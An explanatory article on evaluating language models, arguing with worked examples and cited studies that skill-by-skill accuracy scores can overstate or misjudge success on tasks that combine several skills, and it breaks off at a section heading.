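# Why testing language-model skills one at a time can overstate performance on tasks that combine them

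## What does it mean to test a model's skills one at a time?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in response to a user's input. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with known answers, to measure what a model can do, and they usually report the share it got right. For more detail, some evaluators work out which abilities a task requires, test the model on each one separately, and use the separate scores as a guide to how well it will do on the whole task. That guide can be wrong even when the separate scores are accurate.

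The well-known benchmark GSM8K includes a word problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she earns a day. She has 9 eggs left to sell, so the answer is $18. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* as a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps and require nothing beyond early algebra.

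### Skills and scores

Here, a skill is an ability that a step of a task calls for, such as subtraction or unit conversion. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) requires a skill to be an observable operation that could turn up again in another task, so "percentage-change calculation" qualifies but "finance" is too broad. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, similarly distinguish skills, which concern how a model must operate, from what the question is about.

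That still leaves open how finely to divide a task into skills. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, split the egg problem into three skills in one place (add up the eggs Janet uses, subtract them from 16, multiply by the price) and into five sub-tasks in another. The longer version subtracts Janet's 3 eggs and 4 eggs separately, then adds a step to find how many remain, although the previous subtraction has already produced that number. The skill names also change with the length of the list. With 5 skills for the whole benchmark, the final multiplication falls under "unit conversion and rate reasoning"; with 20 it becomes "monetary cost and change calculation", and with 40 "using unit rates to compute totals". *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which derived eight skills statistically from a table of model scores, does not claim that there is a single correct level of detail. A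 score for a skill therefore always depends on which list of skills was used.

The three-step version is the easier one to work with. As separate questions, its steps might look like this:

| Step | The step as a separate question | Answer | What the evaluator has already worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | Janet eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4. How many does she use? | 7 | Nothing |
| 16 − 7 | Janet has 16 eggs and uses 7. How many are left? | 9 | The 7 |
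| 9 × 2 | Janet sells 9 eggs at $2 each. How much does she earn? | $18 | The 9 |

The 7 and the 9 are intermediate results, which are outputs of one step that a later step needs as input. To solve the whole problem, the model has to produce them itself.

Isolated skill accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right when each question requires only the skill being tested. If an evaluator writes 200 questions like the one in the second row and the model answers 190 correctly, its isolated accuracy at subtraction is 95%. A model's skill profile is its isolated accuracy on each skill in the list. End-to-end success means that the model solves the original problem correctly with no help on the steps between. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as finishing with the expected final state or answer. (An agent is a model set up to act over many steps, often with tools such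 as a web browser.) For Janet's eggs, the grader looks for $18. Checking only the final answer has a small drawback because, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

"Skill" also has a newer, unrelated meaning. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses the word for a folder of instructions and scripts, headed by a file called SKILL.md, that an agent can load when a job requires it. *SkillsBench* (2026) ran agents on 87 tasks with and without such folders and found that curated ones raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. That result measures how much the instructions help, not how well the model can do something like subtraction. The two meanings are easy to mix up in a literature search. For example, two unrelated 2026 papers are both called *SkillEval*. One, by Arda, Zheng and colleagues,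 estimates skill profiles of language models, and the other grades 1,647 SKILL.md documents. From here on, "skill" means an ability of the model.

### Three ways to isolate a skill

The most direct method is to cut a sub-task out of a larger task and supply the inputs it needs, as in the table above. An and colleagues did this with sub-tasks from three benchmarks of arithmetic, harder mathematics and reasoning about time, and scored each skill by the proportion of its sub-tasks that a model solved. Sub-tasks can also be much larger than a subtraction. *ADRA-Bank* (2025) tests systems that carry out academic research in three stages, where the later stages depend on the output of the earlier ones. In its end-to-end mode, the second stage receives the first stage's output even if it is bad. In its isolated mode, the second and third stages receive reference inputs known to be correct. The first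 stage starts from the user's question in both modes, so isolation gives it no extra help.

An evaluator can also write new questions that need only the one skill. For subtraction, one might be "A shop has 52 lamps and sells 17. How many are left?", and a simple template can generate thousands more. But the new questions may be easier or harder than the step in the real task that needs the skill. A question using 52 − 17 is a worse test of whether a model can work out Janet's leftover eggs than one using 16 − 7, and it is worse still if it leaves out the story and gives only the arithmetic.

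Moayeri and colleagues used a method halfway between extracting parts of existing questions and writing new ones. They took worked solutions to existing questions and turned the conclusion of a single step into a new question. For example, one solution to a music problem concluded that the notes were B and E, so the new question was which notes they were. The researchers then asked each question five times and counted contradictions, because a model that contradicts itself must have been wrong at least once. This makes the test easy to grade, but a model that gives the same wrong answer five times will pass.

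A question that tests a single skill can still take several steps to answer, as in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), which compares separate single-skill questions with long tasks that mix skills. A model's score on such questions already depends partly on how well it carries results from one step to the next.

The remaining method needs no new questions. The evaluator labels the questions in an existing benchmark by the skills they require and averages a model's results within each label. Moayeri and colleagues had a language model label about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks. The method is convenient but does little to isolate skills. The egg problem would be labelled addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a model that got it wrong because it multiplies badly would lose marks under all three. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that a low score for one skill may come from weakness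 in another that is often needed for the same questions. Such overlap is common, and questions in the collection that Arda and colleagues labelled required 2.9 skills on average. An average over labelled questions is therefore not strictly an isolated skill accuracy, though both are reported as skill scores.

In the original egg problem, the model has to do more than arithmetic. It has to choose the operations, because the story contains no instruction to add or subtract. It has to find the inputs, which means picking out 16, 3 and 4 and recognizing that the $2 doesn't matter until the end. It also has to work from its own earlier results, including any mistakes, so a model that decides 8 eggs are left will answer $16 even if it multiplies correctly.

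When a sub-task is cut out of a larger problem, the model no longer has to find the inputs or deal with mistakes from earlier steps. It mostly doesn't have to choose the operation either, since "how many are left?" nearly names subtraction. Writing new single-skill questions removes the same difficulties, along with the surrounding task. Labelling keeps all these difficulties because the model still has to solve the whole problem, but the evaluator can't tell which one caused a failure.

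### Why evaluators bother

Two models with the same overall score can be good at different things. Moayeri and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of 2024, and found that their overall accuracies were within 0.4% of one another. Yet Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two on questions that involved computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate on questions that involved applying constitutional law. These figures are averages over questions labelled with each skill, and those questions also involve other skills, but the difference would still matter to someone choosing a model for a law office.

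A total score also gives developers little help in fixing a model's weaknesses. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, call benchmark scores "often descriptive but not diagnostic". A model that fails a reasoning task may reason badly, lose track of information, or be unable to coordinate abilities it has. If a separate test reveals a weakness in subtraction, a developer at least knows to train that skill or give the model a calculator.

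Cost is another reason to test skills separately. According to *PACE* (2026), a single evaluation of an agent can cost thousands of dollars and take days, while tests of individual capabilities are fast and cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a lower figure, a median of roughly $800 in fees to run one agent on eight benchmarks, though the amount depends heavily on the model and the benchmark. Even at the lower price, a team comparing dozens of versions of a system has a reason to look for a substitute.

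Much of the present practice follows CheckList, a testing method that borrowed from software engineering and was introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Programmers routinely check the components of a program one by one with small "unit tests". *Beyond Accuracy* observed that language models don't have components like that, since developers rarely build them one part at a time. CheckList therefore tests behavior, using a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as negation or the order of events, and whose columns are types of test. The simplest type, the minimum functionality test, is a batch of short, easy examples aimed at one behavior. The other types change an input and check whether the output stays the same or moves in the expected direction.

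BERT and RoBERTa, two research models tested on judging whether a text is positive or negative, had scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the benchmark sentences that contained negation. But BERT failed on 74.0% of simple made-up sentences that negated praise after a short interruption, and RoBERTa failed on 30.2%. The team responsible for a commercial Microsoft model had already tested it extensively, yet found many previously unknown bugs in a session of about five hours. In a separate experiment, 18 practitioners had two hours to find bugs. Those who received only a list of capabilities to think about found an average of 5.5 that they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those who worked unaided.

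In these cases the benchmark scores overstated the models' abilities, and testing skills separately exposed the problem. Skill-by-skill testing gives its strongest evidence when a model fails, because a model that fails easy negation sentences has a problem with negation, whatever its total score. Passing is weaker evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues write that passing their fairness tests showed only that models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

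### The objection, and two meanings of "overstate"

The standard objection is that isolated tests leave out two features of the real task. The first is that skills interact. A model may subtract and multiply correctly but still fail to carry the 9 from one operation to the other. The second is that skills depend on the situation. It is easier to subtract when the question is plainly about subtraction than to notice, halfway through a story about breakfast and muffins, that subtraction is needed. An and colleagues, who raise this objection in a study of what happens when models receive some of the intermediate answers, warn that isolated scores "may provide an overly optimistic view of actual task performance".

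That warning can mean two different things. The first is that people can misread separate test scores, even if the model is exactly as good at each skill inside a combined problem as outside it. Suppose a model scores 95% on separate tests of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Problems like Janet's need all three steps, so if the model's mistakes at each step fall on different problems, as many as 15 in every 100 will contain a mistake. This arithmetic is enough to show, without an experiment, that the separate scores don't mean the model will solve 95% of such problems.

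Suppose a more careful evaluator combines the three scores properly and predicts that the model will solve about 86 problems in 100, but it solves 70. The shortfall of 16 is a composition gap, the amount by which success on a combined task falls short of a stated prediction from separate skill scores. The separate tests missed something that affected the model's performance on the whole problems. To establish this, a researcher has to give the same model both the separate steps and the whole problems. The size of the gap also depends on the prediction. Against the careless forecast of 95, it would be 25 problems, 9 of them due to the evaluator's bad arithmetic. A prediction can also be too low, as 86 would have been if the model had solved 92.

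## How often should a task succeed if the accuracy of each skill is known?

The forecast of 86 problems in 100 comes from multiplying the 95% accuracies for the three steps in the egg problem (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857). This is the product baseline, the success rate an evaluator gets by multiplying the isolated accuracies of all the steps. It is only guaranteed to be right if the model's errors on different steps are independent, and often they aren't. Without assuming independence, an evaluator can still calculate the highest and lowest success rates that the separate accuracies allow.

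### Multiplying the scores

Suppose a task needs one subtraction and one multiplication, and the model is 90% accurate at each. In 100 such tasks, it gets the subtraction right about 90 times. If it is also 90% accurate at multiplication in those 90 tasks, it gets both right in about 81. This calculation assumes independence, which means that getting the subtraction right makes the model neither more nor less likely to get the multiplication right.

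This formula predicts low success rates on long tasks even when the model is good at every skill. For a task with 20 steps at 95% accuracy each, the predicted success rate is about 36%. The calculation assumes the model is as accurate at each step as it was on the separate tests, so the rate falls only because there are 20 chances to go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, make the same point with steps at 99%, where the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. They call the formula "only a baseline".

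Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can get before success drops below a chosen rate s. If the accuracy per step is p, the length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, rounded up. For a success rate of one half, that gives 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An evaluator who tested a skill on 200 questions could hardly tell 99% from 99.9%, yet the feasible task is about ten times longer at 99.9%.

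If a model's accuracy averages 95% across the 20 steps of a task and its errors are independent, it completes the task at most 36% of the time. It reaches 36% only when every step has the same accuracy, because the product of the accuracies is highest, for a given average, when they are equal. If the model is perfect at 19 steps and always fails the other one, its average is still 95%, but it never finishes the task. The product includes a factor for every step, even when steps use the same skill, so a task that requires subtraction ten times includes the accuracy at subtraction ten times.

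Researchers often measure composition gaps against this baseline. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) does so for linked pairs of maths problems.

Even if the steps aren't independent, the chance of getting both right is exactly the model's accuracy at subtraction times its accuracy at multiplication in the tasks where it subtracted correctly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use the same rule for longer chains. If a model gets each step right with probability at least q whenever all the earlier steps were right, it gets N steps right with probability at least q to the power N, however the steps depend on one another. But isolated tests don't measure q. A multiplication test contains no subtraction, so it can't show whether the model multiplies better or worse in tasks where it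 has subtracted correctly.

### The highest and lowest possible success rates

A model can't succeed at a combined task more often than it succeeds at the least accurate skill the task requires. If it gets the subtraction right in 90 tasks out of 100, it can get both steps right in at most 90. A model with 90% accuracy on both skills reaches that limit if its multiplication errors fall in the same 10 tasks as its subtraction errors.

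The lower limit comes from counting failures. The model gets 10 subtractions and 10 multiplications wrong, so at most 20 tasks contain an error and at least 80 contain none. The worst case occurs only if no task contains both errors. In general, the worst-case bound is one minus the sum of the separate failure rates, or zero if that is negative. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) state the upper and lower limits, called Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, for any number of components and prove that neither can be tightened without further information.

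| Steps | Accuracy at each step | Worst-case bound | Product baseline | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 32% | 75% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

When the skills' failure rates add up to a small number, the product of their accuracies is close to the lowest possible success rate. For two skills at 90%, the product is 81%, and the possible range is 80% to 90%. How the errors are distributed across tasks can therefore raise success much further above this baseline than it can lower it.

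The bound becomes useless for long tasks or weak skills. As Bhardwaj and colleagues note, it is zero when the average accuracy of a task's m components is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for four components and 95% for twenty. A model with 95% accuracy on each component of a 20-component task could therefore have any success rate from 0% to 95% on the whole task.

An evaluator can narrow the range by scoring several steps on the same tasks and recording which ones succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this on data from a four-stage system. With the success rates of each stage and each pair of stages, they could guarantee a joint success rate of at least about 25%, at their chosen level of statistical confidence. Adding the success rates of the four possible groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%. This takes more work than a skill profile because the evaluator has to run the stages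 on the same tasks, but it requires no assumption about how the errors depend on each other.

### When success falls below the worst-case bound

The imaginary model in the previous section scored 95% on each of three skills and solved 70 of 100 problems. Based on the separate tests, we would expect 15 skill failures in 100 problems, so the model should solve at least 85 even in the worst case, where each failure spoils a different problem. It missed 30, which takes at least 30 failures.

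Correlation between errors therefore can't explain the result. At least one skill must have worked less well inside the problems, or had harder inputs there than on its test, or else the problems required something that no test covered, such as deciding which operation to use. The bound doesn't show which of these happened. By contrast, a result of 92 solved problems is between 85 and 95, so it could come entirely from errors that fall in the same problems.

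*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a much larger shortfall. The researchers trained small blocks of learned input that each made a fixed language model perform one edit on a record, such as changing the name or the total. They kept only pairs of edits that the model performed with at least 90% accuracy individually, so the worst-case bound for every pair was at least 80%. With both blocks in a single call, average success was 7.6%, 1.1% and 2.0% on three sizes of the model Qwen2.5.

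When the model made the two edits in separate calls, with the second edit applied to the output of the first, it succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. This rules out harder inputs as the cause of the failures, which arose when both blocks were present together. The blocks were specially trained and the models were fairly small, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often an ordinary model fails when a user asks for two edits in plain English. But it does show that a model can do well on each of two edits separately and still almost never succeed at both together.

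A small shortfall may be measurement error, because an evaluator computes the bound from measured scores. A score of 95% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and the sum of three such failure rates has a margin of about 5 points. A model that solves 83% of problems when the bound is 85% may therefore not have got worse at any of the skills.

A result inside the limits also doesn't prove that the skills were as accurate in the task as on the separate tests. Suppose a model's accuracy at both subtraction and multiplication drops from 90% on the separate tests to 85% inside the task, but the two errors always occur together. The model will succeed 85% of the time, which is above the product baseline of 81%, so an evaluator who looked only at the baseline would miss the drop in both skills.

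### What correlated errors do

Errors often fall in the same tasks because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model makes no errors in half of a benchmark's tasks and gets each step wrong 10% of the time in the other half. Its average error rate is 5% per step, so it would score 95% on a test that sampled steps from all the tasks. The product baseline for 20 steps is again 36%. But the model completes all of the easy tasks and about 12% of the hard ones (0.9 to the power 20), so its overall success rate is about 56%.

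The exact formula explains the difference. The chance of an error on the first step of a task is 5%. After ten steps without an error, there is a 74% chance that the task is one of the easy ones, and the chance of an error on the next step is only 2.6%. The chance falls because the tasks still free of errors are increasingly the easy ones, not because the model improves as it goes.

This would be hard to spot by looking at two steps at a time. In the example, two steps both succeed 90.5% of the time, and the product baseline is 90.25%. The quarter-point difference is the covariance, which measures how much more often two steps succeed together than they would if they were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that for two steps this gap always equals the covariance. The correlation here is only about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet over 20 steps it raises success 20 points above the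 baseline, and over 100 steps the baseline falls below 1% while the model still succeeds half the time.

When a task has three or more steps, knowing exactly how often each step and each pair of steps succeeds doesn't determine how often all the steps succeed together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) applies this classical result to groups of models. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. All three could succeed together anywhere from 33% to 46.5% of the time.

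Correlations in real systems can be far stronger than 0.05. Bhardwaj and colleagues had one copy of a model hand its work to a second copy. In 90.0% of the cases where at least one copy failed, both failed. Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the correlation. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports 72.7% success on long chains of dependent software requests, compared with the roughly 35% expected from the product, though lenient grading probably accounts for some of the difference.

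Errors in the two skills can also fall on different tasks. Half of the tasks might have awkward subtractions and easy multiplications, and the other half the reverse. A model that is 80% accurate at the awkward step and perfect at the easy one would score 90% at each skill overall and finish 80% of the tasks. That is the worst-case bound, but it is only one point below the product baseline of 81%.

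Engineers have good reason to fear correlated failures in backup systems, where a task succeeds if either of two components works. If each component fails 10% of the time, the task fails 1% of the time when failures are independent and 10% of the time when they always coincide. But if a task needs both components, going from independent to coinciding failures raises its success rate from 81% to 90%.

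### A derivation with the sign reversed

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths and argue that success on long tasks falls faster than the product predicts because errors are positively correlated. An appendix gives a derivation. It considers a task of T steps, each with failure rate ε, and writes the covariance between the failures of any two steps as ρε². (This ρ is not the usual correlation coefficient and can be greater than 1.)

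The derivation starts by working out the variance of the number of failed steps, meaning how widely that number varies from one task to another. The result is Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε², which is correct, and positive correlation does make it larger. The next sentence begins "The probability that all steps succeed is therefore", and the formula that follows says this probability is at most

exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2).

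If the variance in failures per task goes up while the average stays the same, there can be more tasks with many failures and also more tasks with none. This happened in the example with easy and hard tasks. The average was one failure per 20-step task, as it would be with independent errors, but all the failures were in half of the tasks.

Inclusion–exclusion, a standard rule for counting overlapping groups, makes the mistake easier to see. To find the share of tasks with no failure, start with 100%, subtract the share in which the subtraction fails and subtract the share in which the multiplication fails. This removes any task with both failures twice, so the overlap has to go back in:

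no failure = 100% − 10% − 10% + overlap.

When a task requires two skills that are each 90% accurate, it succeeds more often if their errors fall on the same tasks. The success rate is 80% if the errors never overlap, 81% if they are independent and overlap in 1% of tasks, and 90% if they always coincide and so overlap in 10%.

A task of T steps has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of steps, and the correlation raises the chance that both steps in a pair fail by ρε². By inclusion–exclusion, this therefore adds ρε²T(T − 1)/2 to the chance that no step fails. Khanal and colleagues have the same quantity in their exponent, but with a minus sign.

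For more than two steps, the rule also subtracts the overlaps of three failures, adds those of four, and so on. Because of these later terms, joint success can be below the product even when every pair of errors is positively correlated. Positive correlation between pairs therefore does not always help. But the formula in the appendix is supposed to hold for any positive correlation, so one counterexample refutes it. In the example with easy and hard tasks, where ε is 0.05, ρ is 1 and T is 20, the formula gives a maximum success rate of 23%, but the true rate is 56%.

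Khanal and colleagues also support their view with an informal argument that an agent tends to persist in a mistake once it has made one. That may well be true, but if a single mistake is enough to fail the task, persisting in it doesn't make success any rarer. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step and, after its first error, gets every later step wrong. It completes 67% of 20-step tasks. Its average accuracy across all steps is about 81%, because the failed runs contain long strings of errors, and raising 81% to the 20th power gives less than 2%. The persistence of errors therefore makes a baseline from average step accuracy far too low. Testing the steps in isolation would have given an accuracy of 98% and the correct forecast of 67%.

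The results that the derivation was meant to explain remain unexplained. The model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Khanal and colleagues treated long tasks as four times as long as short ones, which predicted 33.0% success, but they observed 22.2%. However, the long tasks were different tasks, and the researchers sorted them by how long a person would need. The individual steps may have been harder, there may have been more than four times as many, or the model may have become less accurate as it went along. Any of these could lower success below the prediction, even without correlation.

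### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume that the model needs every step and never recovers from an error, but neither is always true. A model that adds Janet's 3 and 4 eggs to get 8, and then works out 16 − 8 as 9, has made two errors but will still give the correct answer of $18. A model may also notice a mistake and correct it, which is why Sinha and colleagues list no self-correction as an assumption of their formula. Unneeded steps and corrected errors can raise success above the product baseline, and even above the upper limit. They can't lower it below the worst-case bound, because a model that gets every step right will still complete the task.

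The bound depends on the test questions resembling the steps of the task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when each skill was tested separately. On the combined task, when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, the best model's share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. Neither separate test had required the models to keep a total from one turn to the next.

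## Do models do worse on combined problems than their separate scores predict?

In most experiments that tested the same model on the same skills separately and together, the model did worse on the combined problems than its separate scores predicted. The shortfall ranges from almost nothing on linked arithmetic steps to more than half of the questions for some models on two-step factual tasks. Part of that variation comes from how researchers measure the shortfall.

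Suppose a model takes 100 two-part questions. When the parts come separately, it gets 90 first parts and 90 second parts right, and for 82 of the questions it gets both right. When it has to answer the whole questions, it solves 60, and in each of the other 40 it gets exactly one part wrong. That single result gives four different gaps:

| What the researcher compares | Prediction | Result | Gap |
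|---|---|---|---|
| Whole questions solved, against the product baseline | 81% | 60% | 21 points |
| Whole questions solved, against questions with both parts right separately | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| Failures among the questions with both parts right separately | 0 of 82 | at least 22 of 82 | at least 27% |
| Average accuracy per part | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The gap is smallest when answers are scored per part, because a question with one mistake still earns half marks. The comparisons with the 82 questions don't need to assume that errors are independent, because the researcher counted how often the model got both parts of the same question right.

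### Questions that chain two facts

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named the shortfall the "compositionality gap". They gave GPT-3 models questions that need two facts in a row. One of their questions asks when the person who gave the "I have a dream" speech died. The model has to know that Martin Luther King Jr. gave the speech and that he died on April 4, 1968. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), which repeated the test with newer models, reports that the GPT-3 models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately.

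The retest covered 18 kinds of two-step task, such as going from a book's title to its author and then to the author's birth year, or adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the examples where a model got each step right separately and counted how many it failed when asked for the final answer directly, such as the birth year from the title. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) failed 20% to 100% of these examples, depending on the task.

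A further test covered more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Nearly all of that improvement came at the smaller sizes, since the instruction-tuned 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one. In the OLMo 2 family, the gap fell from 74% to 49%.

These gaps are large partly because of the format. The prompt showed ten questions with short answers and then a new question, so an ordinary model would normally give the birth year without first writing down the author's name. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, had up to 2,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) to do so. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for its ordinary model GPT-4o. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a gap of 31%,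 against 41% for its ordinary model V3. Khandelwal and Pavlick warn that the OpenAI models may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement between them.

For a small experiment from November 2026, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-step chains and tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-1.7B, answered all 40 separate questions correctly, so any of the predictions in the table would be 100%, but it solved only 12 of the 20 combined questions. The other two models each missed at most one separate question and solved 12 and 11 of the combined questions.

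The models often stopped one step early. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark". The percentages are rough because there were only 20 chains, and Qwen3-1.7B solved 14 of them instead of 12 when the wording was different. Yavuz wrote the chains to study the inner workings of small models, so they can't be used to estimate how often a large model makes this mistake.

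### Pairs of school maths problems

Two-step factual questions involve little written reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues instead linked pairs of GSM8K math problems, which a model solves step by step in writing, and compared the results with the product baseline. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands. The answer, 6, becomes the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second problem, which asks for the size of Timothy's locker. Zack's locker is four times as big as Peter's and half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

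Replacing a number in the second problem makes it slightly different from the GSM8K original, so the researchers also tested the models on 1,200 of these altered problems separately. Most models did about as well on them as on the originals, so it is unlikely that memorizing the published answers had inflated their separate scores.

The product baseline suits this experiment better than it suits most tasks. The problems about unicorns and lockers are unrelated, so there is little reason to expect a model that gets one wrong to be more likely to get the other wrong.

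Most of the models scored lower on the paired problems than their separate scores predicted, and the cheaper models fell furthest short. Across four model families, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive one's. A buyer who looked only at GSM8K scores would have seen little reason to pay more, because GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both solved more than 90% of the original problems and cost 25 to 35 times less than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved more than 80% of difficult high-school competition problems but less than 60% of the paired grade-school problems.

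Hosseini and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 27B further on GSM8K problems. Over the first 100 training steps, its scores on single problems and on pairs both rose. By 400 steps, its score on single problems had risen further, but its score on pairs had dropped. This happened whether the training solutions were written by people or generated by the model. A developer who tracked only the single-problem score would have kept training and made the model worse at the combined problems.

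### Common sense followed by arithmetic

Both problems in each GSM8K pair require the same kind of work. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead combines a commonsense choice with a single arithmetic operation. In one question, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the model must work out how many items go in a weatherproof cabinet for electrical items. The electrical items are the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, so the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

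The researchers also wrote each step as its own question. The commonsense version leaves out the numbers and asks which items go in the cabinet. The arithmetic version names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower and asks how many items that makes. People wrote and checked all the questions, and 180 of them formed the main test. Here are the results, in percent, for four of the models and for a group of people:

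| | Commonsense step alone | Arithmetic step alone | Both right separately | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

Across the 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues discuss in detail, models got both steps right separately for 80% of questions on average, but answered 51% of the combined questions correctly. This 29-point gap means that the models failed at least 36% of the combined questions whose steps they could do separately, a figure that is easier to compare with the results for two-step factual questions.

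All 16 models also did worse than their worst-case bounds. Llama 3.3 70B solved 73.3% of the combined questions, while its bound was 90%. How its errors were spread across the questions therefore can't explain the shortfall, and the combined questions may have required something that neither step tested.

One possible explanation is that models don't notice they have a choice to make, because the separate commonsense question asks "which items" while the combined question asks only how many. But the people in the experiment saw the same wording and had no such difficulty. These 45 crowdworkers, who had a high-school education and did the sums by hand, were less accurate than the larger models on the separate steps but more accurate than every model on the combined questions. Their combined score was slightly higher than their score for both steps separately, probably because different people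 answered the different versions of each question.

Alazraki and colleagues also tested whether length explained the gap, since the combined questions are longer than the commonsense ones. When they added the unneeded numbers to the commonsense questions, most models got worse, but by much less than they did on the combined questions. They also tried "self-ask", a prompt from Press and colleagues that makes a model ask and answer its own follow-up questions. It had substantially reduced the gap on other benchmarks, but here it only reduced the average gap from 29 points to 27.

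The same 16 models had almost no gap between separate and combined scores on two older benchmarks whose steps are all of one kind. On MultiArith, which has two arithmetic steps, they were close to perfect on the steps both separately and combined. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions by Press and colleagues, they knew both facts in 53% of cases and answered 52% of the combined questions correctly. More than 80% of their failures on Bamboogle involved a fact that the model also got wrong when asked separately, whereas in about three-quarters of the failures on AgentCoMa, the model had got both steps right separately.

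The Bamboogle result seems to conflict with the large gaps that Khandelwal and Pavlick found for two-step facts in the same year, most likely because of the format. Alazraki and colleagues prompted every model to write out its steps, so it could state the first fact before finding the second. Writing out the steps seems to close the gap when both steps are facts or both are sums, but it didn't when one step was common sense and the other was arithmetic.

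### Training the separate skills

If combined performance depended mainly on the separate skills, training those skills should improve it. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OMEGA* using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that each needed only one of two mathematical skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. They compared its score on these combined problems with its score before the training.

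Accuracy on the separate skills improved, some by a large amount. On problems about rotating polygons, it rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. Accuracy on most combined problems rose by only a few points. The best pairing gained 15 points, while the pairing of greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials did not improve. The gains in the most successful pairings shrank when the researchers replaced skills with related ones, and often disappeared when they replaced both.

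The combined problems in OMEGA are harder than two steps in a row, though, because Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded any that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other. One example asks for the greatest common divisor of the polynomials x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. The training examples ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. Finding the real roots of both polynomials is not enough here, because x² + 1 has none. A model could learn both training tasks perfectly and still lack the idea that solves this problem. The result is good evidence that higher separate scores may not carry over to harder combinations, but weaker evidence about ordinary tasks whose steps follow one another. It also comes only from models with 7 billion parameters.

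*Re:Form* (2025) raises a similar concern in programming. It describes a model trained to write Dafny, a language that lets a computer check whether a program meets its specification. After some training on examples, the model beat much larger commercial models on an existing benchmark, and the researchers began to doubt that the benchmark measured general ability. They built another, DafnyComp, from programs with several functions. To pass, a model has to write specifications that fit together, because a specification that is adequate for one function alone may guarantee too little for another function that relies on it.

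### Long tasks that switch between skills

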